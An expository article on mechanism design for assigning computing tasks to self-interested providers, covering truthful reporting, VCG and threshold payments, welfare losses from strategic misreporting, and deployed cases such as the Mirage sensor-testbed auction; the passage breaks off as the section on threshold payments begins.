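# Allocating tasks to self-interested computing resources: truthful reports, payments and efficiency

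## Task owners, providers and the states only they can see

Allocating tasks to self-interested computing resources is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to set rules for self-interested parties with private information. Task owners gain value when their tasks are completed. Providers, which may be servers, clusters, software agents or teams of people, can do the work at a cost. A scheduler collects reports from both sides, assigns the tasks and decides who pays whom. In many systems it repeats this every day or every minute, and conditions change between rounds.

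A provider knows how much free capacity it has, how fast its machines are running and what one more job would cost. A task owner knows how hard and how urgent its job is. A party's state (economists say "type") is what it privately knows at the moment. The scheduler learns about states only from the parties, who may misreport them to get more work, better machines or more money.

Nisan and Ronen, in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, started from the observation that computers on the internet belong to different people and organisations, and will probably act in their owners' interests. This assumption seems to fit today's software agents too. In the experiments of *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents built on large language models misreported heavily under a matching rule that rewards misreporting, but almost always told the truth under a rule that makes honesty the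 best choice.

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal market that Google runs to reallocate several hundred thousand machine-learning chips among its teams about once a minute. Company-level administrators know the business goals but often don't know how urgent a training run is or whether it could run somewhere else. The engineers know those things but lack the wider view. The paper assumes strategic behaviour because chips are so scarce.

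A more modest version of this problem occurs in British research computing. A user who submits a job to a shared cluster also states a time limit, and the scheduler kills the job if it overruns. Users therefore pad the limit, although a longer one usually means a longer wait. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) report this padding in *FAIR-Compute*, based on a survey of only ten people, six of whom run or support such systems. The answers matched what facility operators had told them in interviews. They attribute padding partly to strategy and partly to honest uncertainty about run times, and a scheduler cannot distinguish the two using the padded limit alone.

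The hidden state can also be a queue. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (2026) concerns labs that share a server, which can process one job per period. Whoever controls access cannot see how many jobs each lab has waiting or what they are worth, and a job may become useless once a conference deadline passes. *IEMAS* (2026) models a market for AI services in which a platform matches clients with AI agents in repeated auction rounds. Each client's value for its task and each agent's cost of serving are private information.

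### One task, two providers

Most of the arithmetic from here on uses a small example. One owner has one task, which is worth 10q to her, where q is the share of capacity that is free at the provider that does it. A provider with more free capacity does the task better and also spends more on it.

| Provider's free capacity, q | Worth to the owner | Cost to the provider | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
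| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Everyone knows this table, but only the provider knows which row applies to it. Provider A has q = 0.8 and provider B has q = 0.5, so A should get the task. Welfare, the sum of all parties' values minus costs, is 5 if A gets the task and 3 if B does. If B claims a higher q than it has, the scheduler may well choose B.

In *Dynamic Mechanism Design for Markets with Strategic Resources*, Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2011) simulated a similar market with a project coordinator and two production teams. The coordinator's value rose with the efficiency of the chosen teams, and each team's cost rose with the square of its own efficiency. In both their example and this one, the task's value to its owner depends on something that only the provider knows. Economists call such values interdependent, as opposed to private values, where each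 party's value depends only on its own state.

### If the scheduler could see everything

Suppose for now that the scheduler can see every state. At the start of each period, it uses the states to assign the tasks. Each party then receives value or bears a cost, and the states change, partly by chance and partly because of the work done. For example, a provider may have less capacity to offer after a period of heavy use and more after an idle one.

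If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the present assignment, the scheduler faces a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the value that each action yields in each state. Solving the process means finding a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in every state. Nath and colleagues add the assumption that, given the assignment, each party's state moves independently of the others', so information about A's machines doesn't help predict the state of B's.

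Gains in later periods are discounted by a factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, so a gain of x that arrives t periods from now is worth δ^t times x today. For example, at δ = 0.9, a gain of 10 two periods away is worth 8.1. In these models, the scheduler and all the parties have the same δ and know it.

Write s for the list of everyone's current states, a for an assignment, and v_i(a, s) for party i's value from that assignment, with costs as negative values. The highest welfare that the scheduler can expect from state s onwards is then

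W(s) = max over a of { Σ_i v_i(a, s) + δ · E[ W(s′) | s, a ] }

where s′ is next period's state and E is the average over what might happen. The formula defines W in terms of itself. The best total from today equals today's value plus the discounted best total from tomorrow, under whichever assignment makes that sum largest. This spares the scheduler from comparing whole futures one by one.

The running example shows why the second term matters. Suppose a new task arrives in each of two rounds, with δ = 0.9. A's capacity drops to 0.5 after a round of work and recovers to 1 after a round of rest, while B's stays at 0.5. In the last round, W is the best available surplus because no round follows. If A does the first task, the total is 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7. If B does it, A returns to full capacity for the second task and the total is 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4, so the scheduler should save A, the better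 provider, for the second round.

That answer depends on δ and on the number of rounds. If δ is below two-thirds, A should go first. A should also go first if the rounds never end, even at δ = 0.9, because A then works every other round anyway, and using it now only shifts the rounds in which it rests. In that case W is 45.8 when A is at full capacity and 44.2 when A is at 0.5, so starting with A gives 5 + 0.9 × 44.2 = 44.8, compared with 44.2 for starting with B.

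Standard algorithms solve such problems in time polynomial in the number of joint states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of parties. Three parties with three possible states each have 27 joint states, and ten such parties have 59,049.

When the states are private, the formula still holds, but the scheduler cannot compute the result. It has the cost table, the discount factor and the probability of every state change, but not each party's current state. If it asks, each party will choose the report that suits it best, given what the others are likely to say, so the planning problem becomes a game. A false report also affects later rounds, because the scheduler predicts future states from what it believes the current ones are.

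### Payoffs, and what to ask of a mechanism

The scheduler's remaining tool is money. A mechanism consists of an allocation rule and a payment rule, and the scheduler applies both to the reports. A party's payoff in a round is its value from the assignment plus the payment it receives; a negative payment is a charge. (Many economists write this as value minus price, where price is the negative of the payment.) Suppose the scheduler gives the task to A, charges the owner 4 and pays A 4. The owner's payoff is 8 − 4 = 4, and A's is −3 + 4 = 1. Their payoffs add up to 5, the same welfare as before, because the payments cancel out.

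Parkes (2008), in *Computational Mechanism Design*, points out that adding value and money in this way assumes that parties have no budget limits and no dislike of risk. A party must be as happy with a coin toss for 10 or nothing as with a sure 5, but a small provider with wages to pay might prefer the sure 5.

An allocation is efficient if no other assignment, or plan of assignments over time, has higher expected welfare. In the one-round example, choosing A is efficient because it gives welfare of 5 rather than 3. Efficiency does not depend on payments, so an allocation can be efficient even if the scheduler loses money on every task.

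A mechanism is truthful in dominant strategies, the stronger of two forms of truthfulness, if honest reporting is best for a party whatever the others report. The classic example is the sealed second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A lab that values a server slot at 10 should bid 10, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. If the highest rival bid is 7, the lab gets the slot for 7. If the highest rival bid is 12, the lab could win only by paying 12 for a slot it values at 10.

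This strong form rarely holds once parties act in turn. Parkes gives the example of an auction with a rising price, in which one bidder values the item at 20 and the other at 15. The second bidder has a strange strategy of bidding 10,000 if the price ever reaches 10. The first bidder, raising the price honestly step by step, triggers that bid and loses. She would have done better to jump straight to 16. Parties that report repeatedly and can see one another's earlier reports can face the same problem. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, say that efficient mechanisms for states that change over time do not in general have dominant strategies.

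The usual substitute is truthfulness within each period. Honest reporting must be the best choice in every period, whatever the others' current states, provided that the others report honestly. Provider A, at 0.8, should gain nothing by claiming 1, whether B is at 0.5 or at 1, as long as B reports honestly. A doesn't need to estimate how likely each case is. But the guarantee covers only what has happened so far, so A may report honestly, take a job, and wish a week later that it had kept its machines free for a better one. Bergemann and Välimäki call the property "periodic" for this reason.

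When values are private and everyone submits one sealed report, the two strengths of guarantee coincide. They differ in the running example because the owner's best report about her task can depend on whether the provider's claim about q is true. She may therefore get only the weaker guarantee, that honesty is best for her as long as others are honest.

Voluntary participation means that an honest party never expects to lose by taking part. The work costs A 3, so a payment of 3.5 satisfies this condition but a payment of 2.5 does not. Budget balance means that the mechanism pays out no more than it collects. Charging the owner 4 and paying A 4 is balanced. Charging her 3 and paying A 5 would benefit them both but leave the scheduler 2 short.

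Both of these also have a weaker version that holds only on average, before anyone knows how things will turn out. The difference is serious for participation, because a provider that expects to earn an average of 1 per round over the year may find itself in a state from which it can only lose, and will then want to leave. Parkes considers the weaker version hard to justify unless the parties can bind themselves before they learn their own states.

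Theorists have the scheduler ask self-interested parties directly for their states because of the revelation principle. If any scheme, such as one with bids and counter-bids, produces the right assignment when every party plays its best strategy, the scheduler can instead ask for the parties' states and play those strategies on their behalf. No party then gains by lying. The principle does not account for the work of computing and transmitting full reports, which can be the main overhead in a large system.

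### Where the question comes from

Nisan and Ronen brought the problem into computer science in 1999. Designers of distributed algorithms had generally assumed that a participating machine would follow instructions unless it was faulty or malicious. Nisan and Ronen imagined heavy jobs moving to idle processors across the whole internet, and noted that the owners of those processors would need a reason to lend them. Economists already had a general payment method for maximising the sum of everyone's values, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. But Nisan and Ronen also wanted to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes its work, and VCG did not suffice because the makespan is a maximum rather than a sum.

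*Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) studies parties whose private states change over time. In one example, a taxi dispatcher wants to match cabs to fares for the highest total profit, but each driver may lie about his location to get more fares. Earlier work on changing environments had dealt with parties who arrive, make a single claim and later depart. Here each party stays in the system and keeps learning new things about itself, so the payments must keep it honest in every period. The planner has a correct model of how each party's state evolves and lacks only the current state.

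In 2011 Nath and colleagues turned this into a market with strategic parties on both sides. In their motivating example, an organisation's sales teams bring in projects and its production teams carry them out. Management can observe neither a project's workload nor a team's current efficiency. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015), a longer treatment, uses the example of hospitals that send medical scans to outside experts. The hospital knows how difficult the case is, the experts know how good they currently are, and either side may misreport what it knows.

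The 2015 paper also sorts the field by whether states change and whether values are private. Vickrey, Clarke and Groves had covered fixed states and private values by 1973. For changing states and private values, the paper cites Cavallo and colleagues and a 2010 mechanism by Bergemann and Välimäki. Claudio Mezzetti covered fixed states and interdependent values in 2004. Once its providers tire and recover, the running example belongs in the fourth group, where states change and the owner's value depends on what the provider knows.

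## How much strategic reporting costs

A payment rule that makes honesty the best choice takes more work to design and run than a flat fee, and it may leave the scheduler with a deficit. A designer should therefore first find out how much false reports would reduce welfare under a flat fee.

The calculation has four steps. The first computes the efficient plan and its welfare from the true states. The second fixes a naive payment, such as the same fee for every job. The third tries every possible report for each party in each state, while the others stay honest, and finds the one that pays that party best. The fourth has the scheduler plan from the false reports, then adds up the values and costs that the parties actually experience.

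### A flat fee in the running example

Suppose provider A has 0.8 of its capacity free and provider B has 0.5. The scheduler charges the owner 4.5 per task and pays it to the provider that does the work. If both providers report honestly, A gets the task.

B can do better by reporting q = 1. The scheduler then calculates a surplus of 6 from B and 5 from A, so B wins. B still has only half its capacity free, so the work costs it 2 and it earns 2.5.

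| | Both honest | B claims q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's payoff | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| A's payoff | 1.5 | 0 |
| B's payoff | 0 | 2.5 |
| Welfare | 5 | 3 |

Welfare falls from 5 to 3, a loss of 40%. B gains 2.5, and the other two lose 4.5 between them.

The 40% loss comes from one lie in one pair of states. A can respond by claiming q = 1 too. The scheduler then cannot tell the providers apart and has to toss a coin, so expected welfare is 4 and the loss is 20%. Now suppose that each provider is equally likely to be at 0.5, 0.8 or 1, independently of the other. The fee exceeds the cost in every row of the cost table, so both providers always want the job and always claim q = 1. A scheduler that knew the states would get an average welfare of 5.33, while the coin toss gives 4.67, which is 12.5% less. This average loss, not the 40%, is the right figure to compare with the cost of a better mechanism.

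The level of the fee also matters. At a fee of 3.5, a provider at full capacity, whose cost is 4, would lose 0.5 on the task. It would then avoid the work by understating its capacity.

False reports can also lead the scheduler to assign work at the wrong time. In the two-round version of the example, the efficient plan rests A in the first round, for a total welfare of 8.4 at δ = 0.9. Under the flat fee of 4.5, an honest A earns only 0.5 in the second round, worth 0.45 today. If A claims q = 1 at the start, the scheduler calculates a total of 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7 from using A first, so A gets the first task and earns 1.5 at once. Actual welfare falls to 7.7, a loss of about 8%. Checking the first round alone would not reveal the problem, because A's surplus in that round is higher than B's.

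### Checking every lie in a small market

In a small market, a computer can test every possible lie in every state. Nath and colleagues did this in 2011 for their project coordinator and two production teams. The task's difficulty and each team's efficiency could be 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 27 states. The market ran for infinitely many rounds, with a discount factor of 0.7. A harder task was worth less to the coordinator. A team tended to lose efficiency after a heavy round and regain it after an idle one.

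The fixed-fee mechanism chose the allocation that would have been efficient if the reports were true. It paid every selected team the same fee and charged the coordinator the total. For each of the 27 combinations, the study compared a party's payoff from honesty with its payoff from lying while the others stayed honest.

Both the teams and the coordinator could profit by misreporting. Like B, a team cannot change its fee through its report, so it reports whatever gets it selected. Nath and colleagues point out that choosing teams by their track record doesn't help, because a team with a good record can still misreport its current state. The coordinator reports the task's difficulty, which affects how many teams the scheduler assigns. The scheduler weighs the teams' real costs, but the coordinator pays the fee, so she will sometimes want more or fewer teams than is efficient.

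Under the fixed fee, the budget always balanced, and the coordinator always paid and the teams always received money, which Nath and colleagues call payment consistency. The fixed fee lacked efficiency, truthfulness and voluntary participation. Nath and colleagues' truthful mechanism had those three properties but lacked budget balance and payment consistency. They plotted the payoffs of individual parties but did not calculate total welfare under the lies. The simulation therefore shows that lying benefits the liar in such a market, but not how much it reduces total welfare.

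### A market without payments

*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) estimates the loss from strategic reporting across many conditions in a setting without payments. A planner has a fixed stock of a divisible resource and visits the recipients one after another. Each recipient knows her own demand, but the planner knows only how likely each level of demand is. At each visit, the planner announces how the allocation will depend on the report, the recipient reports a demand, and the planner permanently hands over the resulting amount.

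The motivating examples are charities and disaster relief. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states had requested more supplies than they needed. An operator who gives labs free machine hours from a fixed stock has much the same problem.

A recipient who needs d and receives x has a payoff of

min(x, d) − k · max(x − d, 0)

where k is the penalty for each unit of excess. With k = 1, someone who needs 0.2 and receives 0.3 has a payoff of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Excess is therefore a nuisance, and nobody wants an unlimited amount. But a recipient who expects the planner to cut her request will inflate it until the amount she actually gets is close to what she needs.

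The planner in this model aims for fairness. A recipient's fill rate is the share of her true demand that the planner meets. At each visit, the planner compares the current recipient's fill rate with the expected result for later recipients, and tries to make the smaller of the two as large as possible on average.

Salamat and colleagues computed this score in three ways. The first-best score comes from using the rule that is best for honest recipients when all of them are honest. The naive score comes from using the same rule when every recipient sends her most profitable report. The truthful score comes from the best rule under which honesty is optimal for recipients. The loss from ignoring strategic reports is the first-best score minus the naive score. The value of truthful design is the truthful score minus the naive score, which is the part of that loss the planner can recover.

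The 1,440 scenarios each had three recipients and varied the size of the stock, the average demand, how much demand varied and in what pattern, and the penalty for excess. Ignoring strategic reports reduced fairness most when the stock was moderately scarce. The loss averaged 36.4% when the stock covered 40% of expected demand and 34.0% when it covered 60%. These figures are differences between fairness scores that run from 0 to 1, so they don't translate directly into lost welfare.

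The peak occurs at intermediate supply because a higher report then brings a noticeably larger amount, which leaves later recipients short. When there is very little to share, the planner gives small amounts even to those who report high demand, so exaggerating gains little. When there is plenty, everyone already gets their full demand and has no reason to exaggerate.

The truthful rule recovered part of the loss. With the lowest penalty for excess (k = 0.1), it raised the score by an average of 12.01% when demand varied little and 7.92% when demand varied a lot. Raising the penalty to 5 in the high-variation case increased the gain to 8.49%. These averages include stock levels at which there was little to recover, so dividing them by the peak loss of 36.4% would understate the share recovered. Salamat and colleagues conclude that the planner loses relatively little by insisting on truthfulness,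 compared with what it can lose by ignoring strategic reports.

The penalty for excess matters because a planner without money has few ways to deter exaggeration. One is to give more than requested at some levels of demand, so that a recipient who overstates a small need ends up with an unwanted surplus. This uses up stock, but the planner needs to do it over a narrower range of reports if excess hurts recipients more. A simpler truthful rule is a cap, which gives everyone what she asks for up to a fixed limit. Exaggerating doesn't help under a cap, because recipients who need less than the limit already get what they need and the rest can't get more than the limit. Salamat and colleagues prove that, with two recipients, a cap is the best truthful rule if the penalty is low enough.

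### Worst cases for simple price rules

A simulation covers only the cases researchers choose to run. For some simple price rules, however, theorists have proved an upper limit on the loss that holds for any user values, under broad assumptions.

The best-known rule is proportional sharing, or the Kelly mechanism. Each user bids a sum of money, pays it and receives a share of the resource equal to her share of the total bids. Bids of 6, 3 and 1 bring shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. According to *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015), several distributed systems have used the rule to allocate computing resources. The rule is attractive because each user sends only one number, whereas to maximise welfare exactly with the standard truthful mechanism, the scheduler would have to know what every possible share is worth to every user.

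Proportional sharing is not truthful. When a large user raises her bid, she also raises the price of everything she was already buying, so she bids less than the resource is worth to her. In a Nash equilibrium, no user gains by changing only her own bid. Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that welfare in such an equilibrium is at least 75% of the best possible, provided that no user values an extra unit more than the previous one. Theorists often state this as a "price of anarchy" of 4/3, which is the best possible welfare divided by the worst equilibrium welfare.

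Welfare reaches the bound when one large user values the resource at 1 per unit and many tiny users value it at 0.5 per unit. The best allocation gives everything to the large user, for a welfare of 1. In equilibrium, a user with share x and value v per unit bids up to the point where v(1 − x) equals the price per unit. Each tiny user has a share close to zero, so the price settles at 0.5. The large user then bids until 1 − x = 0.5, which gives it half of the resource. Welfare is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

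The loss can be larger when supply is not fixed. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* covers a link whose operator can supply more capacity at a rising cost. Strategic users can then reduce the surplus by up to about 34%, and that bound is essentially tight.

Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, reduced the loss under fixed supply while still asking each user for only one number, a bid θ. Everyone pays the same price per unit, and each user's share is proportional to θ^(1/α), where α is a parameter between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is proportional sharing, so bids of 2 and 1 bring shares of 67% and 33%, while at α = 0.5 the same bids bring 80% and 20%. At the lower α, a large user who lowers her bid gives up more of the resource, so she has less reason to do it.

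Welfare under strategic reporting is at least (1 + 2√α) / (1 + √α)² of the best possible welfare. This bound is tight, since some set of users gets exactly this fraction.

| α | Guaranteed share of best welfare | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional sharing) | 75% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The guarantee in the table improves as α approaches 0 but breaks down at 0 itself. There the rule becomes a first-price auction in which the highest bidders split the resource equally, and with n users the best welfare can be n/2 times the equilibrium welfare. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, applied here to ten users, each user values a tenth of the resource at 1 and has no use for more, so the best welfare is 10. If two of them bid 1 and the rest bid 0, the two winners take half each and welfare is 2. Nobody gains by changing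 her bid, provided that each winner pays her whole bid. If winners paid only for the share they received, a third user would gain by also bidding 1.

The paper also simulates users who learn to bid over many rounds by favouring the bids that would have done well so far. α made little difference when all the users' values came from the same range, but a great deal when one of ten users valued the resource at 0.9 to 1 per unit and the rest at no more than 0.1. In the second case, average welfare was 0.504 under proportional sharing and 0.922 at α = 0.1, compared with a best possible of about 0.95.

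So proportional sharing achieved little more than half of the best welfare, well below 75%. This is consistent with the theorem, because the 75% applies only once bids have reached a Nash equilibrium, and bidders who are still learning may be far from one. In *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*, Caragiannis and Voudouris (2014) proved that proportional sharing achieves at least 50% of the best welfare when users don't know one another's values. This weaker guarantee fits learning bidders better because it also holds for coarse correlated equilibria, a looser kind of equilibrium that learning rules of this type approach on average. If users also have limited budgets, the guarantee is between 36% and 50% of a benchmark that takes the budgets into account.

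These bounds apply when the scheduler can divide the resource as finely as it likes and each user's value depends only on that user's own share. They don't cover the running example, where B's lie caused a 40% loss, because that example has a single indivisible task whose worth depends on something only the provider knows.

### Manipulation in working systems

Users of real clusters have exploited allocation rules. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way to share several kinds of resource at once, such as processors and memory. The slides for the paper's conference talk describe two real cases of cheating. One cloud provider had separate quotas for "map" jobs, which process pieces of a data set, and "reduce" jobs, which combine the results. Some users found the map quota too low, so they ran map work in the slots meant for reduce work. A search company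 gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. To reach the required level, users ran loops that did no useful work.

The busy loops wasted machine time, but Ghodsi and colleagues don't say how much, or how many users took part in either scheme. Some lies only move resources from one user to another. In an invented example from the slides, two users share 100 processors and 100 GB of memory. Each task needs one processor and 2 GB, so memory runs out after 50 tasks. One user then claims to need two processors per task. A scheduler that tries to keep everything busy will favour her, because 50 such tasks appear to fill both resources exactly. The cluster still completes 50 tasks, but the other user gets fewer of them, so welfare doesn't change if the tasks are all worth the same.

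Under Dominant Resource Fairness, the scheduler finds the resource each user takes the largest fraction of and tries to equalise those fractions across users. Ghodsi and colleagues present the rule as strategy-proof, assuming tasks are divisible. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) describes a way to cheat when tasks are indivisible. Two users run identical tasks on a cluster with room for four, so each should get two. If one claims her tasks are three times their real size, the scheduler gives her room for one task of the claimed size and gives the other user room for one ordinary task. She then runs three real tasks in her space. The argument is theoretical and does not include data on how many users have tried this.

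Like padded time limits, requests for more processors or memory than a job uses are weak evidence of lying. The paper *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling*, which includes data from a 2,200-node cluster at Yahoo, attributes much over-requesting to caution. A job's needs vary over time and with its input, and users must request enough for the peak or risk having the job fail. Many also create jobs through software that hides the details, so they accept the default settings or make a conservative guess. A designer who treated the whole gap between requests and use as strategic would overestimate what a truthful mechanism could recover.

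The most detailed record comes from Mirage, an auction system for a testbed of 148 wireless sensor nodes at Intel Research. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) covers its first four months, when 11 research projects made 322 bids in a virtual currency and received 312,148 node-hours. An auction ran every hour, and winners paid what they had bid. The designers knew that this rule did not reward honesty, but chose it partly because nobody had a truthful design for repeated auctions of this kind and partly to see what users would do.

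Users soon started to underbid. At first everyone could see the outstanding bids, and one user often bid 1 or 2 when there was no competition. Underbidding does no harm if the user raises her bid when a rival appears, but in practice people bid once or perhaps twice. An auction could therefore close on understated values and give the nodes to the wrong project.

A more damaging tactic was to request shorter blocks of time. Mirage sold time up to 72 hours ahead, and near a conference deadline the whole period sold out. After that, only one new hour opened every hour. A project that wanted 32 hours had to wait for 32 new hours to open, while a project that asked for 16 could take the first 16, however little it bid. Users kept shortening their requests until winning bids were for as little as two hours, which made longer experiments hard to run.

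In late March 2005, the operators switched to sealed bids and a 104-hour window in which every job had to start within the first 72 hours. Short and long requests now competed for the same new hours. Within days a user found another weakness. The system ranked bids by value per node-hour and scheduled them greedily from the highest down. One project had offered 1,590 for 97 nodes for 32 hours, or about 0.51 per node-hour. A rival project bid 130 for 40 nodes for four hours, or 0.81 per node-hour, and won. Everyone else wanted 97 nodes and could not use the remaining 57, so the rival won those too with bids of 5 and 1. It got all 97 nodes for four hours at an average of 0.35 per node-hour, well below the losing project's 0.51.

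Ng and colleagues did not measure the welfare loss, which would have required the projects' true values. They had only strategically chosen bids, from which they could not tell whether the four-hour trick delayed the losing project by a few hours or made it miss a deadline. The system's builders, AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, later reported in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (2008) that selling time through a sliding window made the system unusable for some users. They gave two reasons for not simply adopting second-price payments: they wanted auctions to clear quickly, and the incentive advantages of second-price rules do not automatically carry over when auctions repeat and conditions change.

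On Mirage, the users were the strategic parties. In markets for rented graphics processors (GPUs), the provider may lie instead, much as B does when it claims q = 1. A customer sees a model name, a region and a price, but cannot inspect the machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) treats the provider or reseller as the adversary and tests whether a customer can identify the class of hardware from memory timings alone. The timings matched the expected class on all five rented GPUs tested, from an older V100 to a B200. Five machines are enough to show that the method can work, but not how often providers make false claims.

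Checking the work itself is no easier. Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025) are staff of Lilypad, a decentralised computing network. In *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks*, they explain that repeating a job on another GPU may give a slightly different answer even if both providers are honest. Secure hardware that could confirm the result is not available on every machine, and computing on encrypted data takes too much computation. These difficulties make it easier for providers to cheat, but Boniardi and colleagues don't estimate how many do. A designer of such a market can calculate the loss from a given lie but has to guess how often providers tell it.

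### Language models as bidders and sellers

Software agents increasingly make such bids. Researchers can assign these agents their true values and compare those values with the bids, which the Mirage team could not do with its users.

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) had language models act as sellers and set a reserve price, the lowest price at which they would sell. In a market for computing, a provider acts strategically when it sets its reserve above its cost, and surplus is lost whenever this prevents a worthwhile sale. Human subjects set an average reserve of 27.3, with a standard deviation of 23.2. The models' reserves were lower, varied less and never exceeded 80, and the models sold more often and made slightly more total profit. The experiment measured the seller's profit rather than welfare, but lower reserves should also prevent fewer worthwhile sales.

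A false bid from a language model may be a mistake rather than a strategy. The experiments in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) help separate the two by changing the instructions while keeping the game the same. Models bid in sealed second-price auctions and in auctions where the price rises step by step until one bidder is left. One set of instructions asks the bidder to consider the worst case for each bid. Another describes the second-highest bid as a "price to win" that the other bidders determine. The wording doesn't change the incentives, so if a bidder's behaviour changes with the wording, its earlier bids probably reflected how it understood the rules.

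In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 trials with each of two language models in a sealed-bid auction for a single item, under a rule that makes honest bidding the best choice. One model bid its exact value in every trial. The other did so in only one of its 30 trials, although its bids were usually close to its true value. With both models, the item went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial. The second model's false bids caused no welfare loss because the errors were too small to change who came first. If the bidders' true values had been closer together, the same errors could have given the item to a bidder who valued it less.

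## Setting payments for a single round

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the two models in an auction that is the one-item case of a payment rule for any number of tasks and providers. The rule is easiest to derive when there is only one round and each party's value or cost depends only on its own state, which excludes the example of providers A and B. In the example below, the providers all do equally good work and differ only in their private costs.

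### Groves and VCG payments

Each party i reports a state r_i, which may differ from its true state s_i. The scheduler picks the assignment a* that has the highest total value according to the reports. It then pays party i

p_i = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*, r_j) + h_i

The first term is the assignment's total value to everyone except party i, according to their own reports. The second term, h_i, can be any amount that doesn't depend on party i's report. Theodore Groves published this family of payments in 1973.

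To see why honesty is best, add party i's true value to its payment. Its payoff is

v_i(a*, s_i) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*, r_j) + h_i

Party i cannot influence h_i. The other terms add up to total welfare, calculated from i's true state and the others' reports. If i reports honestly, the scheduler picks the assignment that maximizes this total, so a false report cannot raise it. This holds whether or not the others report honestly, so the mechanism is truthful in dominant strategies.

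Parkes cites a converse that Bengt Holmström proved in 1979. If the parties' possible values are varied enough, Groves payments are the only ones that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy when the allocation is efficient. A designer who wants both truthfulness and efficiency can therefore choose only h_i.

The VCG mechanism sets h_i to minus the highest welfare that the others could reach without party i:

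p_i = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*, r_j) − max over a without i of Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a, r_j)

An honest party's payoff is then its marginal contribution, the welfare with it present minus the best welfare without it. This is never negative if an extra party cannot reduce the best attainable welfare, so participation is voluntary. The condition usually holds in markets, but Parkes gives an exception where an extra robot blocks all the others' paths. He also cites Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry's theorem that, among efficient, truthful mechanisms with voluntary participation, VCG leaves the scheduler with the most money on average.

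### Two tasks and three providers

Suppose that two owners each need one task done, and that three providers have these costs:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Provider 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Provider 3 | 6 | 7 |

The cheapest assignment gives task 1 to provider 1 and task 2 to provider 2, for a total cost of 5. If providers can take several tasks, provider 2 could do both for 4 + 3 = 7 without provider 1. With provider 1 present, the others' cost is 3, so provider 1 receives 7 − 3 = 4. Without provider 2, provider 1 would do both tasks for 7, so provider 2 receives 7 − 2 = 5.

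Each payment equals the second-lowest cost for that task. Nisan and Ronen (1999) pointed out that, without capacity limits, VCG amounts to a separate auction for each task. Provider 1 cannot improve on its profit of 2. If it reports any cost below 4 for task 1, it still gets the task and receives 4, and if it reports more than 4, it loses the task. Provider 3 could win task 1 by reporting a cost of 1, but it would then receive 2 for work that costs it 6.

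The example also shows what h_i does. With h_i = 0, provider 1 would receive −3, so it would pay 3 to do work that costs it 2. A truthful report would still be its best one, but it would do better to stay out of the market.

Now suppose each provider can take only one task. The assignment stays the same, but provider 2 can no longer do both tasks when provider 1 is absent. Without provider 1, the cheapest option is for provider 2 to keep task 2 and provider 3 to do task 1, at a total cost of 9, so provider 1 receives 9 − 3 = 6. Without provider 2, provider 3 has to do task 2, the total is again 9, and provider 2 receives 9 − 2 = 7.

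| | Provider 1 receives | Provider 2 receives | Total paid | Cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several tasks each | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| One task each | 6 | 7 | 13 | 5 |

Scarce capacity raises the total payment by 4, even though the same providers do the same work at the same cost. A VCG payment depends on the cost of replacing a provider, and replacements are more expensive when the other good providers are busy.

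If the owners' values are private too, each owner pays only the cost that her task adds, under the same formula. When providers can take several tasks, the owners pay 2 and 3, which leaves the scheduler 4 short. A later section covers this problem. The calculation also assumes that providers finish the tasks they start. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a data centre that charges £5 but succeeds only 10% of the time. Plain VCG would choose it over a reliable one that costs £10.

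### Threshold payments for providers with one private number

Groves payments require an allocation that maximises total welfare. A designer has more freedom if each provider's private information is a single number, such as its cost per unit of work. Roger Myerson worked out the theory for single-item auctions in 1981. Archer and Tardos's *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* extended it in 2001 to providers that take on varying amounts of work.

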